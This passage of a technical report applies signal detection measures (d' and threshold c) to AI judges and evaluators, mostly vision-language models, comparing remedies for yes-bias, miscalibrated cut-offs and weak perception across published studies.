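| Better judge, neutral threshold | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 329 |
| Weak judge, best threshold | 0.54 | 1.19 | 18% | 7% | 479 |
| Weak judge, neutral threshold | 0.54 | 0 | 61% | 39% | 571 |
| No judge | – | – | 0% | 0% | 500 |

At its best threshold, a c of 1.19, the weak judge misses 82% of the flaws. A neutral threshold would make it worse than having no judge, even though an auditor might call a c of 1.19 badly biased. When the evidence is weak, the judge should rely more on the fact that most outputs are sound. Maniscalco and colleagues show that the best threshold becomes extreme as d' approaches 0. At a d' of 0.2, the best c in this example is 3.2, and the judge would flag almost nothing.

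These costs also change how the effect of explanations in JUPE looks. If the average hit and false-alarm rates held for this mix of outputs, plain justifications would lower the cost per 1,000 from 509 to 471. They would do net harm only if a miss cost more than about 16 times as much as a false alarm. Such a ratio is plausible for a judge that supplies training rewards, but it depends on the use.

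### The ceiling on accuracy

When half the outputs are flawed and both errors cost the same, a judge's accuracy is

½Φ(d'/2 − c) + ½Φ(d'/2 + c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is highest when c is 0, so no threshold can raise accuracy above Φ(d'/2).

| d' | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.54 | 61% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 2.56 | 90% |

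Moving the threshold helps most when a judge already discriminates well. Without explanations, the average judge in JUPE has a c of 0.46 and an accuracy of 59.6% on a balanced set. A neutral threshold would add one percentage point. On SalArt-VQA, a test of defects in generated images, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a d' of 2.45 and a c of −1.22. A neutral threshold would raise its accuracy on a balanced set from 75% to about 89%.

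### Choosing a cut-off from labelled examples

Judges that return a score or a probability are the easiest to adjust. If the probabilities are accurate, the developer doesn't need to know d'. The judge should flag an output when the probability of a flaw exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is 1/11, or about 9%, in the example above. The frequency of flaws doesn't appear because an accurate probability already takes it into account.

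The probabilities are often wrong for a particular stream of outputs. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities, as a detector of alignment failures on 31 benchmarks. Jev ranked cases well, with a median area under the ROC curve of 0.905, but its average probability missed the true share of failures by a median of 12.5 percentage points. A threshold fitted to labelled cases raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.822, and ten labelled cases were enough to reach 0.793. A correction that used no labels made the results worse.

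The gain disappeared on the benchmarks with validated labels, where the default cut-off of 50% had an F1 of 0.721 and the fitted cut-off had 0.694. F1 is also a doubtful target because it doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the probabilities are accurate, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half the best F1. For a best F1 of 0.82, that is about 41%, even if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

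A cut-off that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) used seven vision-language models as safety filters. The score was the probability that a model's answer would begin with the label for unsafe content. The researchers chose cut-offs on one benchmark so that the models would flag at most 5% of safe inputs, then applied them unchanged to a second benchmark. The average false-alarm rate on the second benchmark exceeded 5% for all five scoring methods and was 19.5% and 17.4% for two of them.

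The scores also depended on the prompt. Across 15 wordings of the same task, the score for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. A cut-off is therefore specific to one wording as well as one dataset. Weng and colleagues compared two remedies, both fitted to labels from the first benchmark. One picked the best prompt and recalibrated its scores, and the other recalibrated the average score over all 15 prompts. The table shows the calibration error, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies.

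| | Same benchmark | Other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single prompt, recalibrated | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Average of 15 prompts, recalibrated | 0.049 | 0.097 |

The single prompt is cheaper and slightly better if the judge's work resembles the labelled data. The average is safer if it may not.

Refitting the cut-off on new data usually corrects a misplaced threshold, but it can also reveal that the underlying signal discriminates poorly. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) examined safety signals in the internal states of two vision-language models. Cut-offs meant to produce 5% false alarms produced 35% and 34% on average after a change of dataset. Resetting them on harmless examples from the new dataset brought false alarms back to 5%, but the hit rates were then only 13% and 7%. Those rates correspond to a d' of about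 0.5 and 0.2, so the signals barely distinguished harmful examples from harmless ones.

Setting a false-alarm rate this way requires only examples known to be sound, but a fair number of them. With 100 examples, a threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate will usually have a true rate between 2% and 10%. With 1,000, the range is about 4% to 6%.

Results from text-only models are more encouraging. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that one internal signal separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every dataset, but the best cut-off differed between datasets. Refitting only the cut-off improved results by 2.7% to 23.7%. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) found that a new cut-off recovered much of the performance lost on new scenarios, but differences between training methods remained.

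A cut-off can sometimes be reused without refitting. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) scored single claims in long texts, and moving a cut-off to another dataset lowered F1 by at most 0.028. Moving it to another scoring method lowered F1 much more, because the methods distribute their scores differently. A developer who replaces the model behind a judge should therefore expect to set the cut-off again.

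### Asking the judge to be stricter

Cai and colleagues tried to undo the effect of persuasive explanations on ten of JUPE's judges by adding one of five one-sentence instructions to the prompt. In the table, d' and c are calculated from the average rates, and a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejected.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
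| Persuasive explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | 0.94 |

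The instruction to be conservative worked best, but it undid only about a third of the shift in c. Having the judge work out its own answer first moved the threshold slightly but did not improve discrimination, even though it gave the judge something to compare with the proposed answer. JUPE's judges answered only about half of the questions correctly, so their own answers were often a poor standard.

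The effects on individual judges varied widely around the averages. With the conservative instruction, Gemma 3-12B's hit rate rose by 22.7 points, from 25.8% to 48.5%, and its false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 24.8%. Its d' was 0.64 before and after, so this was almost purely a change of threshold. Gemma 3-4B's hit rate rose by 21.6 points. The other eight judges gained about 2 points on average, and InternVL3.5-8B lost 1.0.

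The same instruction can have opposite effects on two judges. When the judges were asked to summarize the explanation first, the share of wrong answers they caught rose from 16% to 31% for Qwen3-VL-8B but fell from 26% to 16% for Gemma 3-12B. A developer who replaces a judge can't assume that an instruction that made the old one stricter will do the same for the new one.

### Moving the threshold inside the model

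Dong and colleagues moved the thresholds of text-only models by changing the models' internal states. They trained a probe to predict a model's own yes and no answers on FlipAct, which gave them a direction from no to yes in its internal states. They steered each model by adding a multiple of this direction while it answered.

The researchers tested five models on When2Call, a benchmark about when to call a software tool, where a positive c means reluctance to act. Steering lowered c in all five, from 0.78 to 0.59 for Gemma-2-9b and from 0.39 to −0.13 for Mistral-Small-24B. Accuracy changed by at most four points and fell for three of the models. These results alone are weak evidence that steering leaves discrimination intact, because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value.

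In a second, better test of this, the researchers made the shift permanent by training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, a form of distillation. The table shows the results on FlipAct questions not used in training. A positive τ again means reluctance to act.

| | τ before | τ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 | −2.11 | 60% | 64% |
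| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 | 0.86 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 2.17 | 0.30 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.47 | 0.19 | 59% | 62% |

Discrimination did not change significantly in any of the four models. The data rule out all but a small change for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12b, but a larger change remains possible for the other two. Imitating a copy steered in a random direction moved τ at most a fifth as far.

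The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, but whether it helped depended on how often the model already tended to act. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had tended not to act. Where a model had already acted too often, accuracy mostly fell by up to four points or barely changed, and in one case it fell by about ten. In a separate test, steering five models towards action lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 model-benchmark combinations. When the researchers instead used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the steering, accuracy fell in only one combination.

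A much simpler method, adding a constant to the score of one answer word, matched steering in 19 of 20 combinations, with the constant also chosen using 50 examples. A developer who can read the model's scores therefore has little reason to steer it on yes/no questions.

Distillation also mostly taught the models to favour the word "Yes". On FlipAct's reversed questions, most of the shift changed sign, so the same training could make a judge stricter or more lenient depending on how the prompt is worded. But the effect carried over to two benchmarks without yes/no answers, so a preference for "Yes" doesn't explain all of it.

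### Remedies for yes-bias

Several methods for vision-language models target yes-bias directly, and their inventors explain it differently. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) attribute it to attention, the weights that determine how much each position in a model draws on the others. Much of the attention goes to the system part of the prompt (everything before the image), which contains little information about the task. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, they moved all of this attention to the image and the question, in proportion to the attention each already had.

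In the table, a signal is a question whose correct answer is yes, so a negative c means a bias towards yes. The values of d' and c follow from the published accuracies and yes-rates.

| | Yes is right | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → 0.28 |
| HallusionBench | 42% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
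| SugarCrepe | 50% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
| Winoground | 50% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| MME | 50% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 | 0.28 → 0.75 |

The intervention raised the threshold, c, on all six benchmarks, while sensitivity, d', stayed about the same or fell. It helped wherever the model had been answering yes too readily. On BEAF, where most correct answers are no, it happened to move c almost exactly to the best value of 0.29. On MME, the model was already answering yes too rarely, so raising c made its performance worse.

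Chan and colleagues explain the failure on MME differently. They argue that attention to the system part makes the model rely on a coarse impression of the image, which is enough for MME's questions about landmarks and film posters but not for tests that depend on small details. As evidence, they show that the model's internal representations of image and text become less similar after the intervention. But if the intervention had given the model access to finer detail, d' should have risen on the detailed tests, and it didn't.

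Two of their other results also suggest that the intervention moved the threshold. On NaturalBench questions that offer two options instead of yes and no, it raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. When the researchers showed the model a pizza topped with strawberries, it called the scene normal before the intervention and not normal afterward, but its explanation described the topping as unusual both times.

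The method doesn't work as well in other models. It gave no consistent gain in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B and sometimes worsened the yes-bias. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it improved accuracy by at most 0.5%. If surplus attention to the system part causes yes-bias, it does so mainly in some models.

*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (Liu, Deng and Zach, 2025) traces the bias to the language model. Models often answered yes on the GQA version of POPE even without an image, which supports this. The paper also points out that the share of yes answers grew as the absent objects became harder to rule out. That is weaker evidence, because a fixed threshold would produce more false alarms on harder questions anyway.

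Their remedy takes the answer from an earlier layer of the model when that layer looks more reliable. For each layer, they compute the scores that it would give to every possible next word, and then an energy:

energy = −ln Σ e^(score)

The answer comes from the layer with the lowest energy, usually the second to last. On the adversarial GQA questions, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 69.4% to 79.6%. Its c went from −0.97 to −0.30, and its d' from 1.57 to 1.73. On the popular COCO questions, where the model had been close to neutral, c also rose, from −0.14 to 0.36. The model now said yes too rarely, and accuracy slipped from 86.0% to 85.8%.

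Like contrastive decoding, which often pushes answers towards "yes", these remedies apply much the same push whether or not the model needs it. Training can overshoot too. *VaPR* (2025) trained vision-language models on preferences between pairs of answers. The models favoured "yes" on NaturalBench before this training and "no" afterwards, although each answer is right half the time. The paper credits better perception and reasoning, but a change in the share of "yes" answers can't show that they were the cause.

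### When outputs need different thresholds

A single cut-off can correct only the part of a bias that all outputs share. In JUPE, the average c was 0.84 for answers with plain justifications and −0.38 for answers with mismatched explanations. A stricter cut-off would help with the first group but increase false alarms in the second.

Suppose a judge with a d' of 2 receives equal numbers of both kinds of output, and the explanations separate its thresholds for the two kinds by the same amount. The best shared cut-off leaves the threshold 0.61 too high for half of the outputs and 0.61 too low for the rest. On a balanced set, the judge would be right 80% of the time, compared with 84% if each kind had its own cut-off. The judge that counts one candle too many has the same problem if it receives both kinds of prompt.

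Separate cut-offs work if the developer can tell the kinds apart before the judge gives its verdict. Even within one kind, the shifts can vary from output to output, as they apparently did in JUPE. This variation acts like noise in the threshold, so it lowers the accuracy of even the best cut-off.

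## What improves an evaluator's ability to tell flawed from sound?

An evaluator's discrimination, d', limits its accuracy no matter where the cut-off is set. To raise that limit, a developer has to change what information the evaluator extracts from the image or how it uses that information.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues designed a procedure called BIRCH for judges that prefer an informative answer to a correct one. It has three steps:

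1. The judge goes through each candidate answer with the image in view and corrects or removes whatever the image doesn't support. In one example, an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and adds that it can't confirm the model.
2. The judge merges the corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor.
3. The judge compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

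The first two steps take one extra pass, which roughly doubles the time per comparison. The anchor covers the same details as the candidates, so the judge can check every claim against it. A caption written without seeing the candidates often omits the disputed detail, and the judge then accepts false claims. If the judge uses its own answer to the question as the reference, it tends to reject true details that its answer left out.

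BIRCH raised the accuracy of all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points, and reduced informativeness bias by up to 17%. The table compares BIRCH with using the judge's own answer as a reference, for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The values of d' and c were calculated for this report, using the formula for choices between two outputs. A negative c means the judge tends to favor the more informative answer.

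| | Accuracy, better answer more informative | Accuracy, better answer less informative | Informativeness bias | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 0.29 | −0.84 |
| Own answer as reference | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 | 0.28 | −0.67 |
| BIRCH | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 0.83 | −0.70 |

BIRCH nearly tripled GPT-4o's d', a measure of how well it tells flawed candidates from sound ones, while using its own answer only made GPT-4o less inclined to choose the informative candidate. The two remedies look similar on informativeness bias alone. Both use an extra pass, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the difference in d'.

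GPT-4o still chose the worse answer in more than half of the pairs where that answer was more informative. Some of these errors may start in the anchor, because an attractive false claim can survive the correction step. Zou and colleagues also found cases where the anchor was accurate but the judge still preferred the false answer. BIRCH does not address this failure to use an accurate anchor.

BIRCH also depends on perception. When GPT-5 scored the texts for correctness, the original answers averaged 3.1 and 3.2. Anchors written by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.7, and those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4. LLaVA-1.5-13B also gained much less accuracy from the procedure. Since BIRCH makes a judge look at details it might otherwise have skipped, its gains don't prove that the judge had already read those details correctly.

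*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) uses a similar sequence but has the judge describe the images before it examines the answers. The judge then lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its description, assesses both answers and scores them. The description comes first because models pay less attention to the image as their own text grows longer. With an untrained model, this prompt raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 samples, so chance alone could produce differences of up to about 6 points if the errors under the two prompts are independent.

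Training then rewarded the model for correct verdicts and for choosing the same answer when the two answers swapped places. Before the swap reward, the model had picked the first answer about twice as often as the second. Removing such a preference would raise the accuracy of a judge that is right 60% of the time to only about 61%. The trained judge reached 77.0% on a benchmark where the best open models had scored about 64%, so most of its advantage probably comes from a better ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones.

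### Training on small visual errors

Park and colleagues trained a judge, Perception-Judge, on answers that differ from correct ones in small visual details. They began with correct answers to questions about images. For each one, a strong model listed a few visual facts that the answer depends on, such as a colour or a number of objects, and wrote two worse versions. The first changes one or more of those facts but keeps the reasoning intact. The second also adds faulty reasoning. The researchers discarded any version that still reached the right final answer and kept about 3,000 sets, each with a correct answer and two flawed ones.

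The judge has to rank the correct answer above the misperceived one, and the misperceived one above the doubly wrong one. Its reward is the share of the three pairs it puts in the right order, so the reward can be 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0. A verdict in the wrong format also gets 0.

Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The judge writes five verdicts on the same set, and each verdict gets an advantage:

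advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

For example, rewards of 1, 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.39. The advantages are then 1.03, 1.03, 0.17, −0.69 and −1.54. Training makes verdicts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all five verdicts earn the same reward, the judge learns nothing from that set.

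This scaling matters because a judge could earn most of the reward without using the image. If it recognized the faulty reasoning and guessed between the other two answers, its reward would average 0.83. Once the judge ranks the doubly wrong answer last in all five verdicts, the rewards differ only because of the visual error. Dividing by the standard deviation gives those small differences as much weight as the larger ones had earlier in training.

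### Which failure did the training reach?

The table shows the errors of the starting model, Flex-Judge-VL-7B, and the trained judge on pairs of correct and misperceived answers. As before, an error counts as a failure of perception if the judge also wrongly answers a direct question about the image.

| | Failures of perception | Failures of use | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
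| After training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |
| Relative reduction | 29% | 46% | 39% |

A drop in failures of use accounts for 6.5 of the 9.2 points gained. Correcting for lucky guesses on the direct question weakens this result but doesn't reverse it unless such guesses are very common. If the judge guesses right a quarter of the time, failures of use still fall more, from 11.0% to 5.4%, than failures of perception, from 12.5% to 8.9%. This pattern is plausible because Flex-Judge-VL-7B had learned to judge from text alone, and 3,000 examples are few to improve its perception.

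The drop in perception failures doesn't establish that the judge reads images better either. An item stops counting as a perception failure once the judge ranks the pair correctly, even if the judge still misreads the image. The judge might have learned to recognize the style of the altered answers, for example, since the test answers were altered in the same way as the training answers. Asking the direct question on every item before and after training would show whether perception had changed.

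Accuracy on the altered answers rose from 76.6% to 85.7%, which corresponds to an increase in d' from 1.03 to 1.51 if tied scores count as errors. Agreement with human raters improved much less. On pairs of ordinary answers for which people had a preference, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.5%, and d' from 0.44 to 0.53.

Park and colleagues also trained three versions on 10,000 examples each to compare the ingredients.

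| Training | Correlation with human scores | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 62.3% |
| Ordinary pairs of better and worse answers | 0.454 | 64.1% |
| Altered answers, in pairs | 0.458 | 64.4% |
| Altered answers, ranked in threes | 0.476 | 64.8% |

Ordinary training pairs produced most of the improvement on both measures. The altered answers may still be better for teaching a judge to check visual facts, but this comparison can't show whether they are, because human preferences also depend on many other qualities.

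### More reasoning does little for perception

Longer reasoning is unlikely to help much if an evaluator misreads the image. The best recent evidence comes from models answering ordinary questions, not from judging. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and Gemini 4 Carbon attributed 72% when it repeated the analysis. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

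The exact share depends on the mix of questions. In this test, 58% included an image, so most errors would have involved images even if both kinds of question had been equally hard. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, attributes 53% of failures to perception, 41% to inferring what the image doesn't show directly, and 5% to abstract reasoning.

More reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less on vision questions than on mathematical and algorithmic ones. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions in fours and counted a group as solved only if the model answered every question correctly on all four attempts. When the model reasoned at low effort instead of high, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic groups, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision groups. BIRCH shows that additional steps can still help a judge, but in those steps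 the judge goes back to the image to check particular claims.

Replacing the model can help far more. On the vision groups, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. These comparisons don't isolate the vision encoder, because the model developers changed other things too, but they suggest that anyone whose judge misreads images should test a newer model before building elaborate prompts around the old one.

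Reading the image several times might also help. In Kelly and colleagues' test, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on every attempt, and half from questions that it missed only sometimes. Suppose a judge averages the evidence from k readings, and a share r of the noise is the same in all of them. Then

new d' = old d' / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

If the correlation r between the readings' errors is 0.5, four readings raise a d' of 1 to 1.26, and no number of readings can raise it above 1.41. Using several different models may not remove the shared errors. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same question, though they had little trouble with the other three.

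A developer can estimate how much a judge would benefit from better perception by giving it a correct description of the image. *Lost in Perception* (2026) used this test on models solving physics and geometry problems. With verified captions, the models solved a substantial share of the problems they had failed, and the remaining failures pointed to faults in reasoning. Similarly, better perception would not fix the errors a judge still makes when it has a correct description.

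### Larger images, crops and boxes

Sometimes the image is too small for the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents each 28-by-28-pixel area as one unit, so a tie 28 pixels wide and 84 pixels tall fills only about three units. Doubling the image's width and height gives the tie about twelve. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) reports that enlarging small images made models much better at detecting fakes, although enlargement adds no information.

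Large images cause the opposite problem if the encoder has to shrink them. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) evaluated captions of photographs 3,840 pixels wide. CLIP, the model usually used for this, scores how well a text matches an image, but it accepts only 224 by 224 pixels, so a tie 100 pixels wide would shrink to about 6. The paper instead used a Llama model that accepts up to 1,120 by 1,120 pixels, which would leave the tie about 29 pixels wide.

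Cropping keeps the detail and removes distractions. In *DiCoBench* (2026), which tests fine comparisons between images, models did significantly better when they saw only the relevant region. But people had marked those regions in advance, whereas a judge has to find them itself. *MRD* (2025) found that small crops can also make an object harder to recognize by cutting it into pieces.

A model may also ignore the crop, so a cropping tool may not fix a failure of perception. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) found that models with a cropping tool kept relying on the full image when it was sharp enough. The paper attributes this to training in which the full image and the crop had the same resolution, and proposes giving the model a coarser full image so that it needs the crop.

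Cropping can also remove evidence that an evaluator needs. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on 126 generated images from social media, with and without their surroundings. Cropping raised the detection rate of specialized visual detectors by 5.0 percentage points but lowered that of general-purpose multimodal models by 12.8 points. The general-purpose models had been using watermarks and post text. Their detection rate fell by 44.8 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both kinds of clue, and rose by 1.1 points on the 35 where it removed neither. A judge should therefore get the full image as well as the crop. Because this comparison covers only generated images, it has no false-alarm rate, so a change in the threshold for calling an image AI-generated could explain part of each result.

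Tests on evaluators themselves suggest that locating the evidence modestly improves accuracy. *SpatialReward* (2026) trained a judge of edited images in three ways. Its accuracy was 74.3% without location information, 76.1% when it also predicted boxes around the relevant regions, and 77.8% when it used the boxes in its reasoning. The first gain may come from better perception, while the second seems to come from better use of the located regions, since the judge could already find them.

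Other evaluators call tools when they need them. *ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model that can crop images and retrieve document pages before it gives a verdict. According to Paper Notes' summary, the model gained an average of 16.2% on reward-model benchmarks. Training and tools changed together, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

A developer can also assign the visual check to a separate component. The verifier in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) chooses from several scoring functions for each sample, and its instructions tell it to almost always use one that checks visual grounding. Other functions check the final answer or the quality of the reasoning. Separate scores make it easier to see which check failed, although a detector that misses an object will distort the verdict just as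 a weak encoder would.

### Many remedies move both numbers

Improving an evaluator's perception can change c even if the evaluator applies the same rule as before, because it moves the midpoint between the distributions of sound and flawed outputs. The earlier judge flags anything above 1.5 on a scale where sound outputs center on 0. If a sharper encoder moves the center of the flawed outputs from 1 to 2, d' rises from 1 to 2 and c falls from 1 to 0.5. Hits rise from 31% to 69%, while false alarms stay at 7%.

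Fixing a failure of use can have a similar effect. The judge described earlier, which passed a random 30% of outputs without using the image, would have a higher d' and a lower c if it used the image every time. A change in c therefore doesn't mean that a remedy has failed, but the developer should choose the cut-off again afterwards.

Training can also move the threshold without changing sensitivity. *ImageDoctor* (2025) trains a model to draw boxes around flaws in generated images. Part of the reward is 0 if the model draws no box on a flawed image or draws one on a sound image, so the model can't earn that part by flagging everything or nothing. But if misses and false alarms are penalized equally, the best threshold still depends on how common flaws are in the training data. With four flawed images for every sound one and a d' of 1.5, the best c is −0.92. If most images were sound, that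 threshold would flag far too many of them.

CAST shows how hard it can be to separate the two effects. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, noticed that vision-language models pay more attention to the image when asked to describe it than when asked other questions. Their method uses this difference without retraining the model:

1. Find the 100 attention heads whose outputs best distinguish requests for a description from other questions.
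2. Average the difference in those outputs over 1,000 examples.
3. Add 1.5 times that difference whenever the model answers a question.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on two versions of POPE, each with 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects. As before, a hit is a "yes" to a present object, and a positive c is a bias towards "no". The percentages, d' and c were calculated for this report from the published counts.

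| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Popular** | | | | | |
| No remedy | 1,360 (90.7%) | 274 (18.3%) | 86.2% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| CAST | 1,277 (85.1%) | 120 (8.0%) | 88.6% | 2.45 | 0.18 |
| **Random** | | | | | |
| No remedy | 1,340 (89.3%) | 197 (13.1%) | 88.1% | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| CAST | 1,290 (86.0%) | 83 (5.5%) | 90.2% | 2.68 | 0.26 |

CAST more than halved the hallucinations, but it also made the model miss more objects. On the popular version, d' rose by 0.22, with a 95% interval of about ±0.17, while c moved by 0.39, from favoring yes to favoring no.

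By the counts in the table, accuracy on the popular version rises by only 2.4 points. The paper's main results show a much larger gain, from 81.9% to 88.3%, but they start from a lower baseline, which samples its answers.

Even the rise in d' depends on the equal-width assumption. We can test the rise by estimating the original model's hit rate if a stricter threshold lowered its false alarm rate to CAST's 8.0%, though the estimate depends on the slope between z(H) and z(F). With a slope of 0.8, roughly what the rule for close calls produced in the same model, the hit rate would be 82%, so CAST's 85% would be a real improvement. With a slope of 0.56, it would also be 85%, and the stricter threshold would explain all of CAST's gain. On the random version, CAST's 86% beats the 81% and 84% that the original model would get at those slopes.

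Captions provide better evidence that CAST improves discrimination. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained an invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.6%. The share of real objects it mentioned rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.2%, and its captions didn't get shorter. If CAST had only made the model less likely to mention objects, it would have named fewer real ones too.

But more attention to the image didn't always bring more accuracy. Li and colleagues tried basing the method on each of five requests for a description. The request that drew the most attention to the image, 46.8% of the total, gave the lowest average accuracy on POPE, and the one that drew the least, 43.4%, gave the highest. Measuring attention to an image is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether a model reads it correctly.

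### Reporting a remedy's effect

Anyone who tests a remedy should report the hit rate and false-alarm rate before and after it, on the same outputs, along with the numbers of flawed and sound outputs. Accuracy alone is not enough because it combines both kinds of error. CAST's 2.4-point accuracy gain on the popular version reflects 154 fewer false alarms but also 83 fewer hits. Whether that is an improvement for a given user depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common flawed and sound outputs are.

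The fairest way to test a remedy is to compare the new evaluator with the old one after adjusting the old one's threshold so that both have the same false-alarm rate. If the old evaluator returns scores, this only requires choosing a new cut-off on separate examples. If the new evaluator then catches more flaws, the remedy has improved discrimination at that false-alarm rate, whatever the shapes of the score distributions for flawed and sound items.

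For judges that choose between two answers, the equivalent is to report accuracy separately for each direction of the suspected bias. In Zou and colleagues' test, that means one figure for pairs in which the better answer is more informative and another for pairs in which it is less informative. BIRCH raised both figures for GPT-4o, while using GPT-4o's own answer as a reference raised one and lowered the other.
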